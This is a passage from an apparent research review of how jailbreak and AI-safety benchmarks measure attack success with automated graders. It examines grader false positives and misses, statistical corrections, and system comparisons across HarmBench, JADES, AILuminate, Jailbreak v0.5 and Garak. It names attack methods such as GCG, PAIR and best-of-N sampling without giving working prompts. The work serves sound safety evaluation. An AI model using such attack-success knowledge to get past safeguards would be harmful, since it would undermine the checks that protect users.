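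If only the mix of refusals and other responses changes, a team can measure the grader's error rates separately for each type and reweight them to match each new run. Reweighting doesn't help when a new attack produces a style of response that the labelled set doesn't contain.

The mix of harmless responses doesn't fully explain why error rates differ between datasets. The JADES grader had a lower false positive rate on the one of Mu's two labelled sets that contains no refusals, even though harmless responses should be harder to grade there. The sets also differ in their target models, attacks and annotators. For Mu's version of the JailbreakBench grader, the published figures for the set without refusals imply a false positive rate of about 12% and a sensitivity of about 75%. Chao and colleagues had measured 11.6% and 94.5% on their own labels, with a different underlying model. The false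 positive rates are almost the same, perhaps by luck, but the sensitivities differ by about 20 points.

### Differences by topic, model and attack

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation FAR.AI, tested frontier models with requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber harm. Its grader uses GPT-5.4-mini to score each response for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and counts a success only when all three scores pass a threshold. Against human labels on 600 responses, the grader had a false positive rate of 2.3% and a miss rate of 23.6%.

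The miss rate was 33% in biology and 11.4% in cyber. Ignoring the few false positives, a raw rate of 50% would correspond to a true rate of about 75% in biology and 56% in cyber. Applying the overall miss rate to both would raise the biology rate too little and the cyber rate too much.

Error rates can also differ between attacks on the same topic. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if its ASR exceeds 75% in at least one topic. If the grader missed 33% of successes for every biology attack, an attack that always worked would have an expected raw ASR of 67%. But they found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, so the grader probably misses a smaller share of the successes from those attacks.

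Breakdowns like these leave few labels in each group. The published rates imply only about 8 false positives among the 600 responses, so the 7.6% false positive rate that Timm and colleagues report for chemical requests, against less than 3% for every other topic, is based on a handful of cases. The labelled responses came from Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 were added to the tests later and none of their responses were labelled, so applying the measured error rates to them assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on their responses.

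Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that responses to jailbreaks are harder to grade than responses to plain requests. Their graders flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. The researchers excluded one of their twelve attacks from the results because of a limitation in the grader.

The 37.9% false-positive rate can't apply to the whole benchmark if the published results are the graders' raw verdicts. Graders that flagged 37.9% of all safe responses would have reported an overall unsafe-response rate under attack at least twice the published 18.65%. Either the labelled responses were harder to grade than usual, or the published rate already includes some adjustment.

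A grader's bias can also differ between attacks without changing a paper's conclusions. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) compares four versions of an attack that uses images. A human annotator labelled 250 responses across the four versions, with extra labels for responses scored close to the success threshold. Replacing the grader's verdicts with human ones would have changed the four ASRs by +7.2, +1.6, −3.4 and +3.4 percentage points. The grader's bias differed by more than 10 points between two of the versions, but the paper's conclusions held because its reported effects were larger.

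### A coin flip on the hard cases

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 preprint later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that graders do little better than chance once attacks and models vary. Its researchers took 100 HarmBench requests and tried them on four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. They used five methods:

- plain requests, sampled repeatedly
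- GCG
- GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG guided by a grader's scores
- PAIR
- best-of-N sampling, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request

People rated 6,642 of the responses on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 themselves and paid annotators to rate the other 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the annotators' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless verdicts.

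The preprint reports tests of four graders: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The main comparison used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The preprint gives the graders' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. On a balanced set, Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus one, which gives 0.14 or 0.06. At either value, the Rogan-Gladen correction would be useless in practice.

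Accuracy varied with the model and the attack. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B. A different threshold wouldn't have made JailJudge accurate, because on Llama 3.1 8B the chance that it scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 48% (for GCG-REINFORCE) to 64% (for GCG).

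These differences are less certain than the low average. The 2,746 responses cover 20 combinations of model and attack, or about 137 each, so each accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. An accuracy of 45% is consistent with random guessing, and the gap between 45% and 58% is only just larger than chance would explain, even without correcting for the many other possible comparisons.

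The larger problem is that the researchers labelled only responses that another grader, the fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already scored as harmful. They did this to save effort, because most attempts end in a refusal. The labels therefore can't be used to measure how much harm StrongREJECT missed. The selection also removed nearly all the easy cases, including most of the responses that the other four graders would have got right.

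A grader can have near-chance accuracy on this subset and still have high accuracy overall. If such responses make up 10% of a run, and a grader is right on 55% of them and 99% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 94.6%, slightly higher than the 93.2% agreement that Mazeika and colleagues reported for the HarmBench classifier.

The hard cases still matter a lot for an ASR because most of the positives come from them. By the human labels, only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful. If StrongREJECT flagged 10% of a run with that precision and missed no harmful responses, it would agree with people on 92% of responses, but its raw ASR would be more than four times the true rate of 2.2%.

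The preprint swaps these shares, giving the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The percentages don't match the counts, and 78% is also inconsistent with the preprint's statement that the number of responses falls with each step from 1 to 5 on the scale. If it does, responses scored 3, 4 or 5 can't be more than three fifths of the total. The ICML abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* repeats the total of 6,642 but gives no split.

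A precision of 22% does not by itself show that StrongREJECT's error rates have shifted, because precision also depends on the share of responses that are harmful. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the fine-tuned StrongREJECT grader's precision at 83% on 400 human-labelled responses, 64% of them harmful. The grader caught all the harmful responses and flagged about 36% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, its precision would fall to 22% in a run where 9% of responses were harmful.

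The drop from 83% to 22% could therefore have occurred because harm was rarer, because the grader's error rates changed, or both. Human labels on a sample of the unflagged responses would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Combining graders didn't solve the problem. On several requests, the four graders were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. On responses that three of them got wrong, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. Keeping only the 41 easiest requests raised average accuracy to 70%, but the researchers picked those requests using the same human labels, so some of the improvement is probably luck.

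### Regrading old attacks

Another way to look for shifting errors is to regrade the same attacks with a better grader. Chu and colleagues developed a grader, JADES, that agreed with human labels on 98.5% of 400 responses. Those responses came from the same four models and five attacks that the team then regraded, so this validation is better matched than most.

The attack with the largest changes combines a hand-tuned template with a random search for a suffix. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ASR was 93% under the JailbreakBench grader and 69% under JADES. The last column below is calculated from the two rates, assuming both graders scored the same responses.

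| Target model | ASR, JailbreakBench grader | ASR, JADES | Smallest possible share of JADES failures that the JailbreakBench grader flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 49% | 80% |
| Vicuna 13B | 89% | 57% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93% | 69% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 72% | 21% |

If JADES is right, no single pair of false positive and false negative rates can explain these results. With fixed error rates, the expected raw rate from any grader better than chance would rise with the true rate. But JADES gives GPT-4 the highest rate of the four models, and the JailbreakBench grader gives it the lowest. A false positive rate measured on Llama 2 responses would have been badly wrong for GPT-4. For a popular hand-written template tried on GPT-4, both graders reported 0%, so the JailbreakBench grader had no false positives there.

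Chu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' abilities. The template makes a model write out "Step 1" and "Step 2", and a weak model can fill these in without giving any useful information. In one example, a request for a cryptocurrency-mining script produced a neat outline with no code. A stronger model that follows the same template is more likely to supply the missing content, so more of its harmful-looking answers are actually harmful. Error rates measured on weak models may therefore overstate the false positives on stronger ones.

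Some of the drop reflects a stricter definition instead of grader error. JADES asks whether the response would accomplish the attacker's task, while other graders may count a willing but vague answer as a success. The cut-off also matters. Of the 69% that JADES counted on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 55 points were partial successes and 14 were full ones. (Even the 14 may be too low, because JADES downgraded 48 of the 117 responses that people had labelled fully successful.)

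JADES's own accuracy doesn't fully carry over either. When Mu ran it with a different underlying model, agreement on the same dataset was 92.3%. Part of that gap may come from differences in the labels, since Mu's figures imply that about 53% of the responses were harmful, compared with 64% in the counts from Chu and colleagues. Chu and colleagues also tried GPT-4.1 inside JADES, but it often refused to process the harmful text, and its verdicts matched the standard version's only about 61% of the time. A grader therefore needs to be validated again even when its underlying model is upgraded.

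Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, studied Garak, a program that runs many kinds of attack against a model and reports an ASR for each. Most of its built-in graders are simple rules, such as searches for particular phrases. Erez and colleagues ran 25 categories of attack on three models and also graded the responses with Grok 4.1. Grok's verdicts differed from Garak's on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six.

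A third model, GPT-5.2, served as the reference for which grader was right in those 22 categories. By that standard, Garak's graders were 72% accurate overall and Grok 4.1 was 89% accurate, but accuracy varied widely around these averages.

| Attack category | Garak's own grader | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2% | 94% |
| Malware generation | 21% | 95% |
| Controversial topics | 51% | 60% |
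| Encoded requests | 72% | 74% |
| Replaying leaked text | 88% | 79% |

An accuracy of 2% suggests that Garak's rule and the reference were measuring different things, because even random verdicts would usually do better. Grok 4.1 was less accurate than the rules in four categories. A single accuracy figure for either grader would be a poor estimate of its accuracy in most of the rows.

However, the reference labels come from GPT-5.2, not from people. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. The sample averages only eight responses per category, too few to check GPT-5.2's accuracy within each category. Seven of GPT-5.2's ten false positives were in two categories, encoded requests and attacks that use terminal control codes, so its errors also depend on the attack.

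Erez and colleagues report that ASRs can vary by up to 33 points either way depending on the grader. To get this margin, they take the share of verdicts on which Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagree, then add it to and subtract it from the ASR. This is the worst case, where all the disagreements go in the same direction. They also find that the margins depend mostly on the attack and hardly at all on the target model. But their formula uses one agreement rate per attack, so the margins would be identical across models by construction unless they calculated a separate rate for each model.

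### When one positive among many attempts is enough

Error rates measured on single responses are also a poor guide when an attack gets several attempts at each request. Suppose all K responses to a request are harmless, and the grader has the same chance f of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others. The chance that it flags none of them is (1 − f) multiplied by itself K times, so the chance of at least one false positive is

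1 − (1 − f)^K.

With a false positive rate of 1%, this comes to 63% after 100 attempts, up from about 40% after fifty.

| False positive rate per response | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

Ordinary validation sets are too small to establish the low rates this requires. A grader with a 1% false positive rate has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 300 harmless responses, so a perfect score on that many can't rule out the 63% in the table.

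The formula's result depends heavily on its independence assumption. Some requests produce false positives much more often than others, which slows the rise in the share of requests with at least one. In an extreme case, a grader could flag half of the harmless responses to 2% of requests and none of the rest. Its average false positive rate would still be 1%, but after 100 attempts per request, only about 2% of requests would have a false positive.

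Attacks that use a grader's feedback have the opposite effect. GCG-REINFORCE searches for prompts whose responses score highly, which can lead it towards responses that the grader overrates. If the same grader also decides the final result, its false positive rate on ordinary responses no longer applies. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their experiments, where the same model guided PAIR's search and graded the results.

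Nguyen and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone by sending each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times, with no jailbreak. In their main experiment, with one response per request, the ASR for the same plain requests was 0% according to all three graders. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% by phrase matching, 80% by a fine-tuned classifier, and 50% by Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions. After reading through the responses, they estimated it at about 42%, though they call this estimate informal and subjective.

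By that estimate, much of the increase was real, meaning the model sometimes answered requests that it had refused once. The gap between 42% and 50% is four requests out of 50. If Qwen3 graded every response and its errors were independent, a false positive rate of only about 0.15% per response would be enough to produce that gap.

Best-of-N sampling is the attack most exposed to accumulated false positives because it makes so many attempts. In the example that *A Coin Flip for Safety* highlights, best-of-N had the highest ASR before correction but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the grader's precision for that attack.

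This correction suits an evaluation that stops at the first positive. If the search continues and finds more positives for the same request, the attack succeeds if at least one of them is real. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, the chance of that is 1 − 0.78^m for m positives, or 22% for one, 53% for three and 92% for ten. Multiplying by 22% when a request has several positives would therefore understate best-of-N's success rate.

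*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several positives per request. This makes it more likely that the model has produced at least one harmful response to that request, but partly because more responses are examined, which would also be true if the grader flagged responses at random. Collecting more positives helps less when errors cluster, since the grader may wrongly flag ten evasive answers to the same request for the same reason.

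A benchmark could also require several positives before it counts a success. With a false positive rate of 1% and 100 independent attempts, requiring three positives instead of one lowers the chance of a false success from 63% to 8%. But the stricter rule also discards rare real successes. If 1% of a model's responses to a request were truly harmful and the grader made no errors, that request would also have only an 8% chance of reaching three positives. The grader's verdicts would look the same in both cases, but a person could distinguish them by reading the few flagged responses.

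## Does shared grader error cancel when systems are compared?

Many benchmark readers care more about which of two systems is safer than about either system's exact rate. If the same grader judges both, one might expect its errors to affect them equally and cancel in the comparison. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium, relies on this argument in two industry benchmarks. AILuminate v1.0 grades chatbots relative to a reference system scored by the same grader, and Jailbreak v0.5 compares each system's scores with and without attacks. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls the use of a single grader in Jailbreak v0.5 "a strict, apples-to-apples comparison".

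Whether grader errors cancel depends on whether the grader's error rates are the same for every system, and on whether the benchmark compares the systems' measured rates by subtracting or dividing them.

### Subtracting one rate from another

Suppose the grader has the same sensitivity and false positive rate on systems A and B. Each raw rate equals the false positive rate plus J times the true rate, so subtracting one from the other removes the false positive rate:

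raw rate of A − raw rate of B = J × (true rate of A − true rate of B).

As long as J is above zero, the safer system gets the lower expected raw rate, but the gap between the systems shrinks. With a J of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 10%, true rates of 20% and 30% become raw rates of 26% and 34%, so a 10-point difference becomes 8 points. Dividing the 8 points by J gives the true difference of 10.

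Smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from sampling noise. A difference between 20% and 25% would just reach the usual 95% threshold at about 530 responses per system with perfect labels, but would need about 970 with this grader.

Equal error rates also make the corrected difference more precise than either corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows algebraically that specificity cancels out of the difference, leaving only J to estimate. For the HarmBench classifier, uncertainty from the labelled set adds about 4 points either way to a corrected rate when the raw rate is 30%, but only about 0.7 points either way to the corrected difference when two systems' raw rates differ by 10 points.

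If the error rates differ, two more terms appear:

raw rate of A − raw rate of B = (J for B) × (true rate of A − true rate of B) + (true rate of A) × (sensitivity for A − sensitivity for B) + (1 − true rate of A) × (false positive rate for A − false positive rate for B).

For example, suppose both systems give harmful responses at a true rate of 20% and the grader catches 95% of them for each system, but it wrongly flags 5% of A's harmless responses and 15% of B's. A then scores 23% and B scores 31%. With 1,000 responses each, the 8-point gap is about four standard errors, so A would appear significantly safer in an ordinary test. B's expected score would be better than A's only if B's true rate were below 10%, half of A's.

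For systems that resist most attacks, the last term matters most because a 3-point difference in false positive rates adds almost 3 points to the raw difference. *Position* (2025), a critique of safety evaluations, lists "model- and attack-specific biases" among common problems.

Using the same grader for every system doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking. In the regrading by Chu and colleagues, both graders judged all four models, but GPT-4 had the lowest attack success rate under one grader and the highest under the other.

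### Dividing by a reference system's rate

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that covers 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to bad financial advice. A group of language models grades each system's responses, and the system's score is the percentage that the group flags. MLCommons keeps the models and the rule for combining them secret so that developers can't use the grader as a filter and get a perfect score.

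Most grades depend on the system's score divided by a reference score. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their scores.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of responses flagged |
| Very Good | No more than 0.5 times the reference score |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
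| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

Ghosh and colleagues call grader error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, ahead of the choice of prompts and the randomness of responses. They designed the grader to miss as little harm as possible and accepted a high false positive rate, so it probably reports more unsafe responses than there are. They draw an error band around a system's score, using the miss rate for the upper end and the false positive rate for the lower end, and warn that the band can span several grades. But they base the grade on the uncorrected score. They argue that the reference system's score has the same bias, "substantially mitigating this effect's impact on grades".

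A shared bias cancels when one score is subtracted from another, but it doesn't cancel in a ratio. Even with identical error rates, the false positives remain in both the numerator and the denominator:

ratio of raw rates = (false positive rate + J × true rate of system) / (false positive rate + J × true rate of reference).

More false positives bring this ratio closer to 1. In the next table, the reference has a true rate of 4%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% on every system, so the reference's raw rate is 8.4%. These error rates are invented, so the table shows how the grading rule behaves, not how wrong the published grades are.

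| True rate | True ratio | Grade deserved | Raw rate | Raw ratio | Grade given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Excellent | 5.0% | 0.60 | Good |
| 1% | 0.25 | Very Good | 5.9% | 0.70 | Good |
| 4% | 1.00 | Good | 8.4% | 1.00 | Good |
| 7% | 1.75 | Fair | 11.0% | 1.30 | Good |
| 12% | 3.00 | Poor | 15.2% | 1.81 | Fair |
| 30% | 7.50 | Poor | 30.5% | 3.63 | Poor |

The ranking is correct, but systems that deserve four different grades all get a Good. The system with a true rate of 1% is graded one level too low, and the one with a true rate of 12% one level too high. No system could earn a Very Good, because that requires a raw rate of 4.2% or less and even a harmless system would score 5%. In general, no system can earn a Very Good when the false positive rate is more than half of the reference's raw score.

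The reference system helps, as Ghosh and colleagues argue. If the 1% system's inflated score of 5.9% were divided by a reference score free of grader error, the ratio would be 1.46, close to a Fair grade. Dividing by a reference score inflated by the same grader error lowers the ratio to 0.70, which is still well above the correct figure of 0.25.

Subtracting the false positive rate from both scores before dividing would fix the ratio if that rate were known and equal for the two systems, but neither is safe to assume. The reference score comes from small models. In Chu and colleagues' tests, one jailbreak drew more empty but harmful-looking answers from weaker models. If AILuminate's prompts had the same effect on the reference models, the reference score would contain more false positives than the scores of larger systems, and those systems would look safer relative to the reference than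 they are.

Ghosh and colleagues also report that the error band widens as systems get less safe, because false positives are much more common than misses. This would be true if a fixed share of the grader's positives were wrong. If the grader instead flags a fixed share of harmless responses, the safest systems get the most false positives because they produce the most harmless responses. A band calculated on the first assumption could then be too narrow for the safest systems, where an error of one or two points can change a grade.

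### What the top grade requires

A system earns an Excellent only if the grader flags at most 0.1% of its responses, whatever the reference score. MLCommons says the official test uses 12,000 private prompts, so the limit is 12 flagged responses.

A system that never produced a harmful response could still fail because of false positives. If the grader's specificity were 99%, it would flag about 120 of the 12,000 responses, ten times the limit. At 99.9%, it would flag 12 on average, and the system would pass only slightly more than half the time. The grader would need a specificity of about 99.94% to give a harmless system a 95% chance of passing. Showing with 95% confidence that a grader reaches even 99.9% would take about 3,000 human-labelled harmless responses with no false positives.

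The same 0.1% limit applies to each hazard's grade. If the prompts are spread evenly across hazards, each has about 1,000, so two false positives are enough to keep a system from being graded Excellent.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* notes that no system received an Excellent for safety in either AILuminate v1.0 or Jailbreak v0.5. Unless the grader's specificity is measured to a small fraction of a percent, we can't tell whether the systems' responses or the grader's errors kept them from that grade. A system that refuses in one plain sentence has a better chance of staying under the limit for that grade than one that explains itself or offers a safe alternative.

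### Comparing a system with itself under attack

In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) introduced Jailbreak v0.5, a draft benchmark. They sent 1,200 harmful prompts to 39 open-weight models, then sent versions of the same prompts rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. One language model graded all the responses. The main result, the Resilience Gap, is the share of safe responses without attacks minus the share under attack. On average, the safe share fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a gap of 19.81 points.

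Goel and colleagues report that their grader has a "false non-violating rate" of 17.1% and a "false violating rate" of 29.7%. They don't define the denominators, but if all five of their candidate graders graded the same test set, the first must be the miss rate among truly harmful responses and the second the false positive rate among truly harmless ones. Two candidates' results rule out the other readings. One had rates of 84.8% and 1.3%, and the other had 11.4% and 75.9%. If these were shares of all responses, at least 84.8% of the set would be harmful and at least 75.9% harmless. If they were shares of each grader's "non-violating" and "violating" verdicts, at least 84.8% of the set would be harmful according to the first candidate's rates, but at most 24.1% according to the second's.

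The chosen grader has a sensitivity of 82.9% and a J of 0.532. If its error rates were the same with and without attacks, the true drop would be 19.81 / 0.532, or about 37 points.

But the published scores rule this out. A grader that flags 29.7% of harmless responses can't give any system an expected safe share above 70.3%, and many of the scores are higher:

- Without attacks, the average over all 39 systems is 79.89%, and 11 of the 12 hazard categories have averages above 70.3%.
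- The grade boundaries on MLCommons' results page are 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3% of responses flagged. They imply a reference system with about 15.4% flagged, or 84.6% safe.
- Three systems earned a Very Good without attacks, so at least 92.3% of their responses counted as safe.

At least two systems scored above the ceiling even under attack. No system earned better than a Good, so all three Very Good systems fell. Goel and colleagues report that one fell two grades, to Fair, so the other two fell to Good, which requires a safe share of at least 76.9%.

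The 37-point figure would require a true harmful rate of −18% without attacks, which is impossible, so the false positive rate of 29.7% is too high for most of the benchmark. Goel and colleagues measured that rate on 921 labelled items that they had altered with all the attack techniques, and such a set may contain many more hard cases than ordinary prompts produce.

The correction could also make the Resilience Gap smaller. If the published error rates hold on average under attack, the true harmful rate is about 19%, so the gap can't be more than 19 points. Its size depends on the grader's false positive rate without attacks, which Goel and colleagues don't report for their text benchmark. The table assumes sensitivity is 82.9% with and without attacks.

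| False positive rate without attacks | True harmful rate without attacks | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | about 0 points |
| 10% | 14% | 5 points |
| 15% | 8% | 12 points |
| 20% | almost 0% | 19 points |
| 29.7% | −18% (impossible) | 37 points |

The same published averages could therefore result whether the attacks have no effect or account for nearly all the harm. A gap of zero is unlikely, because all but one of the attack techniques lowered at least one system's safe share by more than 30 points, slightly more than a rise in false positives from zero to 29.7% could cause alone. But the table shows how much the average depends on an error rate that nobody has published.

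Goel and colleagues had the opposite gap for a separate benchmark that combines text and images. They report that grader's error rates on the original prompts but not under attack. On the original prompts, it missed 5.5% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 9.0% of harmless ones. Correcting the difference between results before and after an attack requires error rates for both conditions.

Comparing hazards raises the same difficulty. The safe share for sexual content fell by only 6.41 points, far less than in any other category. The systems may really have been about as unsafe on that topic before the attacks as after. But if the grader had a lower J on sexual content than on other topics, the measured drop would also be smaller, even if the attacks worked just as well there.

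Goel and colleagues presented v0.5 as a draft. They wrote that the grader was less accurate than they would accept for version 1.0, but argued that its signal was stable enough for the "noise-compensating structure" of the grades to work. They replaced the AILuminate v1.0 grader partly because it was built for a setting in which most responses are safe, which may not be true under attack. That is a good reason to expect the new grader's error rates to differ between the two conditions as well. MLCommons lists as a limitation that the benchmark's "error rates [are] not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

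### The later versions

MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in early 2026 with a more accurate grader. In February it published an intermediate version, 0.7, with a classification of attacks but no new scores. MLCommons (2026) reports that in its experiments a grader's overall accuracy could hide systematic blind spots, and recommends checking graders separately on each family of attacks.

Version 1.0 appeared in October 2026. The error rates that Maple and colleagues report for its graders give a J of 0.457, lower than the 0.532 for v0.5. The two labelled sets may differ in difficulty, so the lower J doesn't prove that grading got worse.

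Their finding that responses to jailbreaks are harder to grade means that grader error can distort the Resilience Gap even when the same grader scores both conditions. If the grader makes more false positives under attack, some of the measured drop in safety comes from the grader's lower accuracy. If it misses more unsafe responses under attack, those misses hide some of the real drop.

### When a shared correction makes the comparison worse

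Benchmark developers could try to fix comparisons between systems by measuring the grader's error rates on one system and using those rates in the Rogan-Gladen correction for every system. James Fiedler, a researcher at the job-search company Indeed, tested this approach in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (May 2026). His data concern answer correctness rather than safety, but the algebra is the same.

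When two systems are corrected with the same error rates, the corrected difference between them is the raw difference divided by J. If the raw difference has the wrong sign, the corrected one does too, and it is larger. In the example where A and B both had a true rate of 20%, correcting both with A's error rates turns the false 8-point gap into one of almost 9 points. With a weaker grader, the gap would grow much more.

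Fiedler first simulated pairs of systems whose true accuracy differed by 5 points. In one set of simulations, the grader's J was 0.3 for the first system and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the second. The shared correction became more biased as the gap between the two J values grew. When they differed by 0.3, the correction was more biased than the raw difference, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with labels from each system kept coverage close to 95% throughout.

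He then used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose answer key gives the true result. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions and wrote out their reasoning. The grader, Mistral Large, received the reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler set aside a third of the questions to measure the grader's errors. For the shared correction he used only Qwen's labels, as a team might if it had already paid to label an old model's answers and then had a new model to test.

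On the biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

| Method | Models whose answers needed labels | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | None | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared Rogan-Gladen correction | Qwen | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections | Both | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | Both | +14.2 points | +9.0 to +19.5 |

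The shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excludes zero by a wide margin. This happened because Mistral Large's sensitivity differed between the two models. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so it was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers.

Measuring the error rates separately avoided the confident mistake, but the resulting interval was too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval also excluded the true value. Because the grader is so weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled third of the questions, where Gemma may have done better by chance.

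### The difference in J as a warning sign

Fiedler proposes reporting the difference in J between the systems being compared, with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is strong evidence against using the same correction for both systems. In the biology comparison, the difference was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, so this check would have revealed the problem.

An interval that includes zero is weaker evidence, as Fiedler acknowledges. On the mathematics questions, Gemma led the other model by only 0.3 points, and the interval for the difference in J ran from −0.25 to +0.02. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

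The check would also miss some differences in grader error even with larger samples. J is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, so it stays the same if both rise by the same amount. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 5% on one system, and 95% and 15% on another. J is 0.80 for both. If both systems have a true rate of 20%, the first scores 21% and the second 31%.

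Something similar happened with Fiedler's engineering questions. Mistral Large wrongly accepted about 36% of Gemma's incorrect reasoning and 20% of Qwen's, but its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma. These differences partly offset each other in J, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Gemma's true lead was 1.2 points, but its raw lead was 9.3 points, and the shared correction raised it to 20.8 (interval 12.2 to 31.9). The interval for the difference in specificity excluded zero, so comparing the two error rates separately would have revealed a problem that comparing J missed.

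For safety benchmarks, comparing false positive rates between systems is usually more important than comparing false negative rates, but you can only detect large differences with small labelled sets. If a grader wrongly flags about 10% of harmless responses, 100 labelled harmless responses from each system let you estimate the difference in false positive rates to within about 8 percentage points either way. Narrowing that margin to 2 points would take roughly 1,700 responses from each system.

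## Why do benchmarks that measure grader error leave it out?

Benchmark developers rarely explain why they publish uncorrected rates, so readers mostly have to infer the reasons from how developers use their human labels. Developers do defend some related choices, such as using an over-cautious grader or keeping the grader secret.

### Labels for choosing a grader

Most teams collect human labels to choose a grader and don't use the labels after that. All four of the 2024 benchmarks worked this way. In MLCommons's checklist of things that could go wrong with AILuminate, one remedy Ghosh and colleagues list for a poor grader is to keep improving it "until performance threshold is achieved". The calculation doesn't account for the errors that remain after that.

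*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cites guides from LangChain and Microsoft that recommend rechecking against the same human-labelled set when the grader changes. A replacement grader does need checking at that point, but error rates can also change when the model being tested changes.

This explanation is a strong inference because it accounts even for teams that had everything they needed to correct for grader error. For example, Chao and colleagues knew both of their grader's error rates but still reported its verdicts without correcting for them.

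Outsiders often can't correct a benchmark's results because the published statistic doesn't give them enough information. HarmBench's agreement figure and the kappa in SORRY-Bench's main text don't show which way the errors go, so nobody can use them to correct a rate. This explains why later papers quote HarmBench results uncorrected, but not why Mazeika and colleagues left them uncorrected, since they had the labels and could have counted each kind of error.

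### Corrections that give impossible or unfamiliar numbers

A developer who tried the correction might well decide not to publish the result. The next table uses JailbreakBench's published error rates to correct its GPT-4 results.

| Attack on GPT-4 | Published ASR | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random search with a hand-tuned template | 78% | 80% |
| PAIR | 34% | 27% |
| GCG suffixes found on another model | 4% | −9% |
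| A popular hand-written template | 0% | −14% |

Two of the four corrected rates are impossible. Statisticians, including Greiner, have warned that correction can make an estimate worse, but the benchmark papers don't cite this as their reason for leaving it out, so the link is again an inference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* advises that when the grader is weak, the right response is often to "treat all estimates with more caution" instead of switching to another estimator.

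This is a good reason not to publish a corrected rate on its own, but it doesn't justify leaving out grader error altogether. The negative numbers mean the published false positive rate doesn't fit these GPT-4 responses. The false positive rate for PAIR's responses is then unknown too, so the true figure behind the 34% could be well above or below 27%.

Developers also want new results to be comparable with old ones. Garak, the attack-testing program, converts each ASR into a z-score, which shows how far the model is from the average of a set of reference models. The documentation for garak warns that updating this set very often "makes it hard to compare results". The same worry may discourage correction, although the warning isn't about grader error. (Correction would not affect these z-scores if the grader had the same error rates on every model, because it would shift and stretch all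 the rates in the same way.)

Comparability is a weak reason for not correcting raw rates. A team can print the corrected rate next to the raw one, as Caldwell and colleagues did for ScopeBench, and anyone can apply the same formula to older raw rates. Raw rates from different graders aren't comparable anyway, as the GCG experiment by Wan and colleagues showed. MLCommons already accepts breaks in its own series, since it requires anyone who publishes results from a retired version of AILuminate to describe them as obsolete.

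### Caution and secrecy

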